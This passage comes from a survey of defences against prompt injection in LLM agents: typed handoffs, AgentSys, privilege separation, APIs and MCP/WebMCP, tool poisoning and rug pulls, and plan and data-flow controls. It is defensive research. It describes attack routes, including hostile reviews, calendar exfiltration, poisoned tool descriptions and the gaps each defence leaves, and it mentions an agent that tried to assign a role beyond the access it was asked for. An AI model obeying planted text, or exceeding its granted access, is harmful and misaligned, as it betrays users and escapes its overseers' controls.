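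Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in a conventional version and a version with a typed handoff. They attacked both versions of each agent with the same fixed injection.

| Agent | Model | Utility, conventional | Utility, typed handoff | Attack success, conventional | Attack success, typed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
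| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The typed handoff stopped every attack. It did not measurably reduce the success rate of two of the agents, but the other succeeded about a third less often.

### The shopping agent: two scores per review

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products taken from real sites. It turns the user's request into a search, opens the pages of promising items and buys one. The conventional version reads the customer reviews on each page, where a reviewer can plant text to manipulate the agent.

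In the typed version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10. One is for how strongly the review supports the product, and the other is for how relevant and coherent the review is. The agent takes the median of each score across the reviews. It also notes the number of reviews so that it can be cautious when there are only a few.

Each score has 11 possible values, so a review can produce only 11 × 11 = 121 different messages, or about 7 bits (log₂ 121). A 200-character text of only lower-case letters and spaces can take 27<sup>200</sup> forms, or about 950 bits. A developer could list all 121 messages and test what the agent does with each one, which nobody could do with every possible review. Even an attacker with complete control of the quarantined model can only pick one of the 121 messages, and the most harmful to a product would be a 0 for support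 and a 10 for relevance.

Taking the median limits how much that choice can change the result. Suppose five honest reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, so the median is 8. One false review with a score of 0 leaves the median at 8, although it would lower the average from 8.2 to 6.8. Four false reviews lower the median only to 7. Five, as many as the honest reviews, lower it to 3.5, and six lower it to 0. The median therefore protects a product with hundreds of honest reviews much better than one with two. The relevance score doesn't add to this protection, because the agent takes the median of each score separately, so an irrelevant review still counts fully towards the support score.

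Jacob and colleagues ran 500 shopping requests five times each and counted a request as successful if the agent earned the full reward in at least three runs. They attacked the agent by adding an injection to one randomly chosen review of the product it was supposed to find. Under attack, the conventional agent no longer chose 31.7% of the products it had chosen without the attack. They did not test the effect of several false reviews on the same product.

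The rise in utility is three requests out of 500, so it is probably due to chance. The result is also weak evidence of how much useful information the scores preserve. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. The reward depends on whether the product has the attributes and price in the user's request, so an agent that ignored the reviews might have done just as well.

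### The calendar agent: a list of times

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by exchanging emails with the other person until they agree on a time. A hostile correspondent could use those emails to access the user's private calendar.

In the typed version, the quarantined model turns the email thread into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots, such as Friday at 15:00. It puts the meeting's description and location into an opaque variable. The privileged model compares the times with the user's calendar and either proposes new ones or ends the exchange and adds the meeting to the calendar. If it proposes new times, a separate model that has no contact with the quarantined one writes the email.

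Jacob and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of invented people, each person with 10 to 30 calendar events. Every event description contained a marker, and an attack succeeded if the marker appeared in any email the agent sent. The conventional agent leaked the marker in 63 of the 100 exchanges. When nobody attacked, the conventional agent found a time that suited both people in 90 exchanges, and the typed version did so in 91.

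The agent lost nothing because it needs little from the emails besides a time. But a real correspondent might offer Friday at three only if a colleague can come too, and the schema has no field for that condition.

### The bug-fixing agent: places in the code

Software projects usually let anyone report a bug, so bug reports are untrusted text, and they are hard to reduce to a few values. For the conventional version, Jacob and colleagues used mini-swe-agent, an existing agent that reads the report, explores the project's code with shell commands and edits it. They tested it on 180 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from real projects.

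The typed version has four parts. First, a quarantined agent reads the report, investigates a copy of the code and fills in the handoff. This contains:

- the category of bug, from a list of about fifty, such as an off-by-one error or a memory leak
- the expected scope of the fix, from three options
- a list of suspicious regions of code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as the suspected source of the bug

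Code keeps a numbered list of the project's files, made before the run, and uses it to turn each file number back into a name.

Next, a planner reads the handoff, explores a clean copy of the code and writes three plans for a fix. The plans can be free text because the planner never sees the bug report. A judge then compares the plans in pairs. The judge sees the report, the quarantined agent's reasoning and its attempted fix, so an attacker might influence it, but it can return only the number of the best plan. Finally, the privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan and repairs another clean copy.

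The injection was an instruction to create an unrelated file in the project's main folder. The conventional agent created it for 178 of the 180 bugs and the typed version for none. Without an attack, however, the conventional agent fixed 123 bugs and the typed version fixed 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. A report may explain what the program ought to do, for example, but the handoff can only give the location of the faulty code and the general type of fault.

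They consider 45.0% substantial because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.0% on the benchmark without any defence. The comparison is rough, since they had removed feature requests and some other cases from their version of the benchmark. They did not test an agent with an empty handoff. Such an agent would have had to guess what was wrong in the project, so the handoff presumably accounts for most of the 81 repairs.

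### What the guarantee covers

One fixed injection per agent would be weak evidence that a trained model resists injection, because another wording might work. That matters less here because the quarantined model can pass on only two scores, however an attacker words a review. The zeros therefore mainly confirm that Jacob and colleagues built the route correctly.

But the guarantee covers only text that takes that route. In the shopping agent, the privileged model still reads the rest of the item page, including the product description. On a marketplace such as eBay, the seller who writes that description is also a stranger, and an injection in it would reach the privileged model directly. In the bug-fixing agent, the planner and the privileged agent trust the project's code, which may include comments by outside contributors.

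Opaque variables can open another route for injection. The calendar agent copies the attacker's meeting description into the user's calendar without showing it to the privileged model, but that model can read the calendar. If the user arranges another meeting the next day, the model could read the description there, in a source the design treats as trusted. The experiment covered only one exchange per pair, so it could not reveal this problem. A developer could prevent it by continuing to treat the description as untrusted wherever it is stored.

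The quarantined agent also has to be isolated from the rest of the system. The quarantined half of the bug-fixing agent is a version of mini-swe-agent, so, unlike Willison's quarantined model, it can run commands. Jacob and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers and gave the later agents clean copies of the code. Without those precautions, an injection could do damage before the quarantined agent passed on any values.

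An attacker keeps some influence even when only typed values reach the agent that acts. Costa and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could choose the next task from a list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. An attacker who controls that model can have the email forwarded without writing any of the words the agent receives. A fixed list therefore rules out only the commands that the developer left off it, and lists of descriptions of the text are safer than lists of actions. The values can also be false, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection.

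Limiting strings to a short length reduces what an attacker can say, but the attacker still chooses the words. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could turn the documentation of an outside library into a strict list of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection would be unlikely to survive this. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on their work, Willison (2025) doubts that this is safe, because a creative attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a function's name.

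The method also requires developers to design a schema for each task. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on 52 other bugs to settle on the schema for bug fixing, and they leave automatic schema design to future research. Every agent also needs at least two models or sub-agents, which adds to its running costs. A trained model needs neither the schemas nor the extra model or sub-agent.

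### Letting the agent write the schema

Two designs from 2026 avoid hand-written schemas by having a language model decide, during the task, what information it needs. Both allow that information to be returned as strings, so neither has the guarantee of a typed handoff.

In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start by observing that planted text stays in an ordinary agent's context, so the attack can succeed at any later step. In undefended AgentDojo runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they first appeared in the first tool output, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

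In AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, the main agent states which fields it wants before it sees a tool's output. It might ask for a list of colleagues, each with a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the output and returns those fields in JSON, and the main agent never sees the rest. Because the main agent makes its request first, text planted in the output can't make it ask for more. But a name is a string, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it can contain an attacker's instructions. The code that accepts the worker's answer checks only that it is valid JSON, not that it matches the requested fields.

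AgentSys workers can also call tools. If a worker tries to do something with outside effects, such as sending a message, another language model compares the call with the user's request. If that model rejects the call, a sanitiser removes anything in the tool output that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.66% to 0.78%, and utility rose slightly, from 63.54% to 64.36%. Separate contexts without the checker and sanitiser reduced attack success to 2.19% but lowered utility to 56.10%. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. On ASB, another benchmark, attacks on AgentSys succeeded 4.25% of the time.

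Wen and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at the returned fields. A hand-written attack succeeded in 1.43% of cases. An attack that a second model refined over repeated attempts succeeded in 2.06% of cases overall and 6.94% of the banking cases. These rates are low, but they cover only one small model and two kinds of attack, and nothing in the design prevents a better attack from succeeding more often.

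Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, take a similar approach. When their agent calls a tool, a language model specifies the data it expects, with its format and limits. An age, for instance, should be a number between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only the data that fit. The limits are instructions to the model, so they work only if the model follows them. And if the user wants a summary of an email, the expected data are the whole body of the email, including any injection. For these cases, Yu and colleagues add a second module, which shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module has the model delete the passage that prompted the call.

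With both modules, the average attack success rate on three open models fell from between 7.93% and 10.49% to between 0.00% and 0.34%. These averages include a run without any attack, which lowers them. Against the strongest of the three attacks, all of which were static, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell from 26.45% to 4.53% with extraction alone and to 0.53% with both modules.

The utility loss was much larger than in AgentSys. Without an attack, gpt-oss-120b's utility fell from 61.86% to 48.45%, and qwen3-32b's from 83.51% to 45.36%. With extraction alone, qwen3-32b's utility was 63.92%, so both modules contributed to the loss. Yu and colleagues found that the second module often removed information the agent needed because it mistook normal data for something that triggered a tool call.

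### Separation or types?

The low rates in these experiments may be mostly due to separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts, rather than to restricting what passes between them. Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested the two measures separately in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They ran 22,899 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages, against an agent based on gpt-5-mini. They then tried the 649 successful attacks on three versions of the agent with added defences.

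The first version still used a single agent, but it had to summarise emails in JSON. In the second, one agent read the email and another, which could send messages, saw only a summary in ordinary prose. The third used two agents and a JSON summary. The attacks succeeded in 14.18% of cases with JSON alone, 0.31% with two agents alone and 0% with both.

None of these versions used typed values. The JSON had free-text fields for a summary of the email and for suggested actions. In the combined version, injected content leaked into 63.7% of the summaries. The sending agent received that content but didn't act on it. Cheng and Tsao suggest that the summaries removed the persuasive framing that made the attacks work.

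Their result is stronger evidence for separating the reading and acting models than for passing free-text summaries between them. People had written all 649 attacks for an assistant that read the email itself, not a summary from another model, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks adapted to the new design. A score of zero on fixed attacks doesn't show whether the attacker's words never reached the acting model or reached it but happened not to work.

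Researchers are still looking for ways to control values without losing the flexibility of an ordinary agent. *CapLite* (November 2026) describes a design for small models in which the program extracts typed candidates from tool outputs. The model may pick one of these candidates but cannot write its own values, though the bodies of the messages it sends are still free text.

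## The case for giving agents APIs instead of web pages

In a typed handoff, the agent's developer must design a schema and a quarantined model must fill it in. With an API, the service has already declared the fields, and its own code fills them from a database. A keyboard's price, for example, reaches the agent as a number from the shop's records, so no language model has to extract it from a web page.

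Using the API can also keep the page's adverts, reviews and hidden text out of the agent's context. An API can return only the fields a task needs and accept only the operations the shop has declared, such as searching the catalogue or placing an order. The shop can also give each caller different permissions, so that a price-comparison agent can search but can't buy. An agent in a browser often works in the user's logged-in session, where it can do whatever the user can.

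*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that websites offer an interface designed for agents, with only the information an agent needs and a limited range of actions. This interface might let an agent do more than the site's present API allows but less than a human visitor can. The paper sets out principles and deliberately includes no prototype, so it doesn't show how much safer such an interface would be.

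### One purchase by two routes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a wireless keyboard for under $100 from a shop where many sellers list products. freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026), a tutorial for web developers, describes tools that would suit this task. The agent gives the search tool a phrase, a maximum price, a minimum rating and a list of features. It then passes a result's ID to a second tool, which adds that product to the cart. The table compares whose text would enter the agent's context at each step if it read the shop's pages or used an API like this.

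| Step | Reading pages | Using the API |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the shop offers | The shop's menus, other companies' adverts | The shop's names and descriptions for its tools |
| Searching | The shop's menus, sellers' product titles, paid listings | The shop's product IDs, prices and average ratings, sellers' product titles |
| Checking a product | The seller's description, customers' reviews, adverts, any hidden text | The fields the agent requests, which may include the seller's description |
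| Adding it to the cart | The shop's text, the seller's title, suggestions for other products | The shop's confirmation |
| Paying | Forms from the shop and the payment company | The shop's order number and total |

With an API, a hostile seller can still put malicious instructions in a product title, but the agent sees no ads, and it sees reviews only if it requests them. It may not need reviews, because the shop's code has already applied the user's limits on price and rating.

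The API's advantage shrinks if the user wants a keyboard quiet enough for a shared office and the shop has no field for noise. The agent then has to request descriptions or reviews, which are free text whether they come from the API or a web page.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way for agents to call tools other people have built. A service runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The agent's program connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema for the values the tool accepts. The agent's program puts this list into the model's context, and the server runs whichever of its tools the model calls.

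A server may also declare an output schema for its results. The input schema limits what the agent can send, so only the output schema helps against text planted in a result. Both use JSON Schema, a standard notation that can restrict a field to typed values but also allows strings of any length.

According to the change list from the Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision of 28 July 2026 lets tools use every feature of the current version of JSON Schema and allows any JSON value in the field for structured results. A single string is a JSON value, so a tool can return a page of free text as its "structured content" and still comply. Developers can use the protocol to restrict results, but it doesn't require them to.

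MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year, and a directory of over 950 servers that users can connect to Claude. The July revision brought the protocol's authorisation rules closer to OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting one program limited access to an account with another. Anthropic no longer runs the protocol alone. Minutes from the W3C (2025), the main standards body for the web, list MCP among the donations to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation.

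### WebMCP

An MCP server works without a web page. WebMCP, a proposal led by engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts tools in the page itself. Its tools are modeled on MCP's, but it is otherwise a separate system.

*WebMCP*, an unofficial community guide, explains how an agent can call a web page's functions. When a page loads, its JavaScript registers tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. An agent in the browser requests the current list of tools and calls one with values that fit its schema. The browser runs the page's own function in the user's logged-in session and passes the result back to the agent. The user can watch the page while this happens.

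Google's documentation site, Chrome for Developers (2026), describes two ways to make a tool. Developers can write a JavaScript function (the imperative method) or annotate an existing HTML form (the declarative method). Either way, an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it offers any tools. According to the documentation, schemas can define both inputs and expected outputs, but the guide's sample tool, which adds an item to a to-do list, has only an input schema and returns a line of text. The sample booking tool in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration page, also has only an input schema. An input schema helps the agent put the right date in the right field, but it doesn't constrain the tool's answer, which is where an injection would come in.

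In late 2026, WebMCP was still an experimental draft from a W3C community group, which cannot issue W3C standards. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, notes that several of its basic functions had changed within the year. Chrome offers it in versions 149 through 156 as an "origin trial", in which sites sign up to use an unfinished feature with real visitors. Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. By November, Microsoft's Edge also had a trial, and OpenAI's desktop app for ChatGPT supported WebMCP.

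Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's browser engine, formally opposed the proposal in June. Grigsby (2026) reported this with approval in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The team argued that if agents find a site hard to use, the site's developers should improve its HTML and accessibility labels, which would also help disabled people and everyone else. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had not settled its position on the proposal by November.

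The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, had not reached a resolution either. In an interim comment on 26 October (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026), the group saw value in WebMCP but worried that it creates a description of each page that only agents can see, and that some sites might eventually become unusable for people. Some members also wanted the declarative method finished before the imperative one ships. Dominic Farolino of Google had told the group in August that developers in Chrome's trial had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative ones about 20,000 times. A page registers its tools again whenever it loads, so these figures are a poor measure of how many sites have tools or how often agents call them.

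### Success and cost

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three agents on WebArena, a benchmark of everyday tasks on working copies of websites. The agent that only browsed completed 14.8% of the tasks, the agent that only called APIs completed 29.2%, and a hybrid that could switch between the two completed 38.9%. Models have improved so much since then that these percentages are out of date.

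In one task that illustrates the gap, the agents had to count the changes a certain user had made to a software project on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The browsing agent opened the project's history, scrolled past other people's changes until it reached its step limit, and answered that there were none. The API agent wrote three lines of code that fetched the history, selected that user's entries and counted them.

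That solution has a security advantage that Song and colleagues don't discuss. GitLab's response included a title and a message for every change, all free text written by contributors. But the agent's code processed the response and output only a count, so none of that text had to enter the agent's context. An agent could also process a web page with code, but the code would have to extract the data from a layout that may change.

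The size of the benefit depended on the site. GitLab had 988 documented API operations, while the benchmark's copy of Reddit had 31 undocumented ones and lacked basic functions such as searching posts. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing documentation from the site's code and had to create some new operations themselves, which is help an agent on the real web would not have.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, ran a more controlled comparison. They built four mock shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a purchase. One agent browsed the HTML pages. The second called each shop's own API through MCP. The third used NLWeb, a Microsoft system that lets an agent ask a site a question in ordinary language and get back JSON with standard field names. The fourth used retrieval-augmented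 generation (RAG) to search an index of text that a crawler had copied from the pages, and used ready-made functions for the cart and checkout.

The table gives averages over four models from 2025. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards an agent for finding all the right products and penalises it for adding wrong ones.

| Agent | Tasks completed exactly | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
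|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The MCP agent beat the browsing agent on every measure, but so did the RAG agent, which searched the text of ordinary pages. Part of the improvement came from better search, because Steiner and colleagues gave the MCP, NLWeb and RAG agents the same kind of search by meaning, while the browsing agent had to use the shops' own search boxes. The browsing agent did slightly better on vague requests, such as finding a compact keyboard for remote work, scoring 0.63 to the MCP agent's 0.59. APIs helped most with filling carts and paying, where the MCP agent scored 0.92 and the browsing agent 0.77.

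The token savings should outlast these models because they depend mainly on the size of web pages. Lù and colleagues point out that the code of a single page can exceed a million tokens, much of it needed only to display the page. At $2 per million tokens, an agent that read such a page at each of 20 steps would cost about $40.

### Evidence on security

Neither of these comparisons included an attacker. The RAG agent was the cheapest and most successful, but it read the sellers' text from the pages, so efficiency shouldn't be treated as a sign of security. Song and colleagues' best agent was the hybrid, which is exposed to text from both pages and APIs. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could plant the same injection in a product review and have the same agent buy the product once through the page and once through the API.

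*MIRAGE* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It tested five agents that operate mobile apps by reading the screen, with injections placed in content that other users had written. The attacks succeeded between 23.0% and 30.2% of the time, depending on the model. Success varied more between apps and between attackers' goals than between models. The researchers conclude that app designers should worry more about how much user-written text is visible than about which model reads it. This suggests that an interface showing less of that text would be safer, but also that an API returning all the same comments might help very little.

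The other study suggests that the kind of file an injection appears in also affects whether an agent follows it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, planted identical instructions in different files of software projects. An agent based on GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in documentation and to-do files as in code or data files. If models treat API results like data files, they might follow an injection in a data field less often than one on a web page. But an agent also has to read an API's documentation, in the form of tool descriptions, before it can call anything.

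### Tool descriptions as a way in

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025 that an MCP server could hide instructions for the agent in a tool's description, an attack it called tool poisoning. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The agent's context usually contains the descriptions from every connected server, so a description from one server can affect how the agent uses another server's tools. Even a perfect output schema would not prevent this, because the description is free text that enters the context before the tool returns any output.

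*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) examined reports of such weaknesses in seven programs that connect to MCP servers, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. It describes a delayed version, the "rug pull", in which the hidden commands take effect only after the agent has used the tool a certain number of times, so a developer who tried the tool once or twice would see nothing wrong. The study rates a program as low risk if it keeps system, user and tool text in separate contexts, requires a person to approve each action, and restricts the model's ability to chain tool calls on its own.

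The strength of this objection depends on who chooses the services. A company that connects its agent to five known services can read the descriptions beforehand and have its software reject any later change. A browser agent gets new, unreviewed descriptions from every site it visits. A malicious site could already plant text in its pages, so WebMCP doesn't introduce a new attacker, but it may make that site's attacks more effective because agents have to rely on tool descriptions to choose what to do.

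WebKit's engineers also cite the WebMCP specification's caveat that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior", in a response quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*. A tool described as checking a price could place an order, and the schema would not reveal this, since both actions may use the same fields.

### Chrome's guidance

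The Google Chrome Labs demonstration page promotes WebMCP as faster and "more secure" than having agents read pages. Google's guidance for agent developers, published by Chrome for Developers on 9 June 2026, is more cautious. It warns of "malicious manifests", meaning tool definitions with hidden instructions, and of "contaminated outputs", in which a trustworthy site returns hostile text that someone else wrote, such as a user's comment. It also says that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

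Some of its remedies are fixed rules in the agent's program. The program should reject any tool result above a set length and let the agent deal only with sites relevant to the user's task. It should also ask the user to confirm actions, and assume that every tool changes something unless the site has marked it as read-only.

Other remedies rely on models. The guidance recommends spotlighting, and rates base64 encoding as suitable for high-risk uses and simple delimiters only for low-risk ones. A classifier can scan tool descriptions before the agent calls any tool, then scan each result and replace suspicious ones with an error message. A second language model, the critic, can check whether a planned tool call fits the user's request, usually without seeing the untrusted text.

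In separate guidance for websites, updated in September 2026, Chrome for Developers advises sites to attach the label untrustedContentHint to any tool that returns text from users or other outside sources, and another label to any tool with serious consequences, such as one that transfers money. It also recommends keeping tool descriptions under 500 characters, names under 30 and each result under 1,500.

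Nearly all of these measures would work just as well for an agent that reads pages. The label for untrusted content is an exception, because ordinary web pages have no standard way to mark which parts came from strangers. Trained models and spotlighting both depend on that information. But the label covers a whole tool, so a shop whose search tool returns both prices and reviews can't label only the reviews. The shop could solve this by offering one tool for typed values and another for text.

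The labels have two other weaknesses. First, the site supplies them, so they protect users of an honest shop against its dishonest reviewers, but a malicious site can omit them or mark a harmful tool as read-only. Second, the guidance lists the untrusted-content label among its "deterministic" safeguards, but recommends implementing it by mentioning the label in the system prompt and spotlighting the text, so its effect still depends on the model's behavior. Code can enforce the length limits, but an injection can easily fit within 1,500 characters.

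In the TAG's discussion on 3 August, WebMCP's supporters argued that it should not have to solve these problems. Farolino said that agents already mix up data and mishandle personal information on ordinary pages, and that this should be fixed in the agent and the browser. Sarah Drasner, another supporter, wanted the group to compare the risks with WebMCP to the risks without it. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, replied that a web platform feature has to improve on current practice, and that adopting WebMCP with its security problems unresolved would make things worse. Drasner's comparison is the right one for a user who will run an agent either way, but it is also the one with the least evidence.

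### Who would build the APIs

An agent can browse a page without help from the site, but somebody has to build and maintain an API. The plan in Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, the notice that announced the Chrome trial, is for site owners to write the WebMCP tools themselves, for the tasks they value most. An owner who doesn't want agents, or has no developers to spare, may never write them. Song and colleagues noted in 2024 that Amazon had no API for shopping.

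Lù and colleagues explain why existing APIs fall short. Most cover far fewer actions than the site's pages do, and site owners often refuse requests from programs that call the API too frequently. Adding the missing actions can take a lot of work that benefits only users of agents. When the API lacks an action, the agent has to return to the page and all the text on it.

They also see a reason for site owners to cooperate. Browsing agents load full pages repeatedly, which costs owners money and can slow the site for human visitors. Many owners respond with tests to block software, but these also hinder people. A separate interface could give agents their own queue, and coding agents might do much of the work to build it.

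Lower running costs may not persuade a site funded by advertising to offer an API, because the API keeps the adverts that provide its income out of the agent's context. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) criticises the work on MCP and similar protocols for addressing only access and not the economic model that open access for agents would need. Shops have a better reason to offer an API, because they earn money when an agent buys something. A platform can also build the tools once for many shops. An engineer deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts told the TAG in August that the storefronts already had tools to search the catalogue, show versions of a product, look up store policies and manage orders. Forums, news sites and review sites, which carry much of the text that strangers write, have less to gain.

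Agents can also use APIs that a site's owner hasn't offered to them. Many pages fetch their data through internal APIs built for the site's own use. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents discover these and share what they find, so that each agent doesn't have to work them out again. This would give agents much of the speed of an official API but less of the safety, because the owner hasn't promised what the fields will contain and the shared descriptions would be another source of untrusted text. Lù and colleagues add that internal APIs are designed to be called by a browser. An agent that calls one directly with a powerful key may skip the password prompts and two-factor checks that would have stopped it on the page.

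## The case for limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training, typed values and APIs all make it harder for planted text to steer an agent. The remaining approach is to limit the damage from attacks that succeed anyway. Ordinary code checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks some of them, regardless of what the model has read or how confident it is.

The main argument for limiting what a deceived agent can do is that attackers can easily try again. An email that fools one agent in a thousand would still fool a thousand agents if sent to a million. Better training reduces the number fooled, but the attacker can send more emails or change the wording. If the code lets an agent send documents only to people in the user's address book, an email can't make it send one to anyone else, however the email is worded.

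The same limits also guard against mistakes an agent makes without being deceived. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. A second model caught the error, but a rule barring the agent from assigning that role would also have stopped it.

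### The NCSC's advice

In his article for the NCSC, David C advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can use the agent's tools as if given direct access to them. He therefore wants ordinary code to limit what the agent can do.

He takes one design rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The stranger who sent the lunch email can't send mail from the user's account, so an agent that has read the email shouldn't be able to either, though it could still tell the user what the email said.

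David C also recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed tool calls may give them away. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, which attackers can reword endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests the system may not be a good use for a language model.

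The rule about privileges resembles a theorem in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), which was proved with the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The theorem covers agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted and have a monitor, written in ordinary code, that checks every tool call. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted text. An injection causes a leak only if it reveals something the attacker could not have learned from the reference agent.

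For example, suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection causes an additional leak only if it obtains something else, such as a password reset code, because anyone can already get the calendar without an injection.

Dongol proved that an injection adds no leaks if the monitor permanently removes every tool the injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. This holds however the attacker words the text, provided that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the user's secrets. If the monitor removes the email tool even one step after the agent reads the hostile message, the agent can use that step to send out private data it already holds.

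The drawback is that an agent can't answer an email after reading it. Dongol's definition doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tools. Under that definition, a monitor that blocks every call is perfectly secure. The theorem also covers only leaks, not attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything.

### Four design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action. Besides the dual-model and map-reduce designs, they describe four patterns that restrict the agent in other ways, and try out all six in ten case studies.

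In the action-selector pattern, a model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might link to the customer's last order, or open the password or payment settings. No outsider's text reaches the model, so an outsider can't inject anything. However, the chatbot can't read the order to answer a question about it, and the developer has to foresee every action customers will need. A customer's own message can still make the model pick the wrong action.

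A plan-then-execute agent decides on its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and then makes only those calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add another call, but it can change the email's text. The planned tools may also be able to do more harm than expected. An agent that plans to find and move some files could end up moving private ones to a public network drive.

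Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program. To send the schedule, the model writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe. A program can handle more complicated tasks than a list, and other software can inspect it to see where each value goes. But the quarantined model might still follow malicious instructions in a calendar entry, so the text of the email is no safer than before.

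Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own message, which the user may have written on purpose or pasted from a malicious website. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search. The program then deletes the customer's message from the context, and the model writes its answer from the search results alone. The answer can't reflect any details in the message that the search left out. The customer's text could also distort the search, and any injection in the records it returns would still reach the model.

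### What a fixed plan leaves open

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. A sensible plan is to read the email, search the user's recent messages and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, the email could get the agent to search for something confidential and hide it in the reply, using exactly the three calls in its plan.

Sometimes the recipients depend on the data too. An agent asked to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday must work out who they are from past emails and meetings, some of which may have come from an attacker. A fixed plan protects the choice and order of actions, but not the values that go into them. To protect the values, the program has to track where each one came from.

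### Tracking where values come from

Data-flow tracking labels each value with its origin and checks the label before an action uses the value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm but must find his email address in a chat channel:

1. The program reads the channel. Other people can post there, so the program labels the messages untrusted.
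2. A quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the messages. The program labels the address untrusted too, because a value inherits the label of the least trusted data that went into it.
3. The program prepares to send the message. The words "Meeting at 3pm" are part of the plan, so they are trusted.
4. A policy forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients. The address has the wrong label, so the program does not send the message.

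If an attacker had posted a false address for Bob, a fixed plan would have delivered the message to the attacker, since every step was in the plan. The policy prevents that, but it would also block Bob's real address if it came from the channel, because the label records only where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The agent would have to get the address from the user or from a contact list that the policy treats as trusted.

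CaMeLoT builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which a privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the policies whenever the program calls a tool. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it calls any tools. If any path through the program breaks a policy, CaMeLoT shows that path to the model and asks for a new plan. This avoids starting a plan that would have stopped halfway. Checking the whole program also allows rules about order, such as requiring an approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network.

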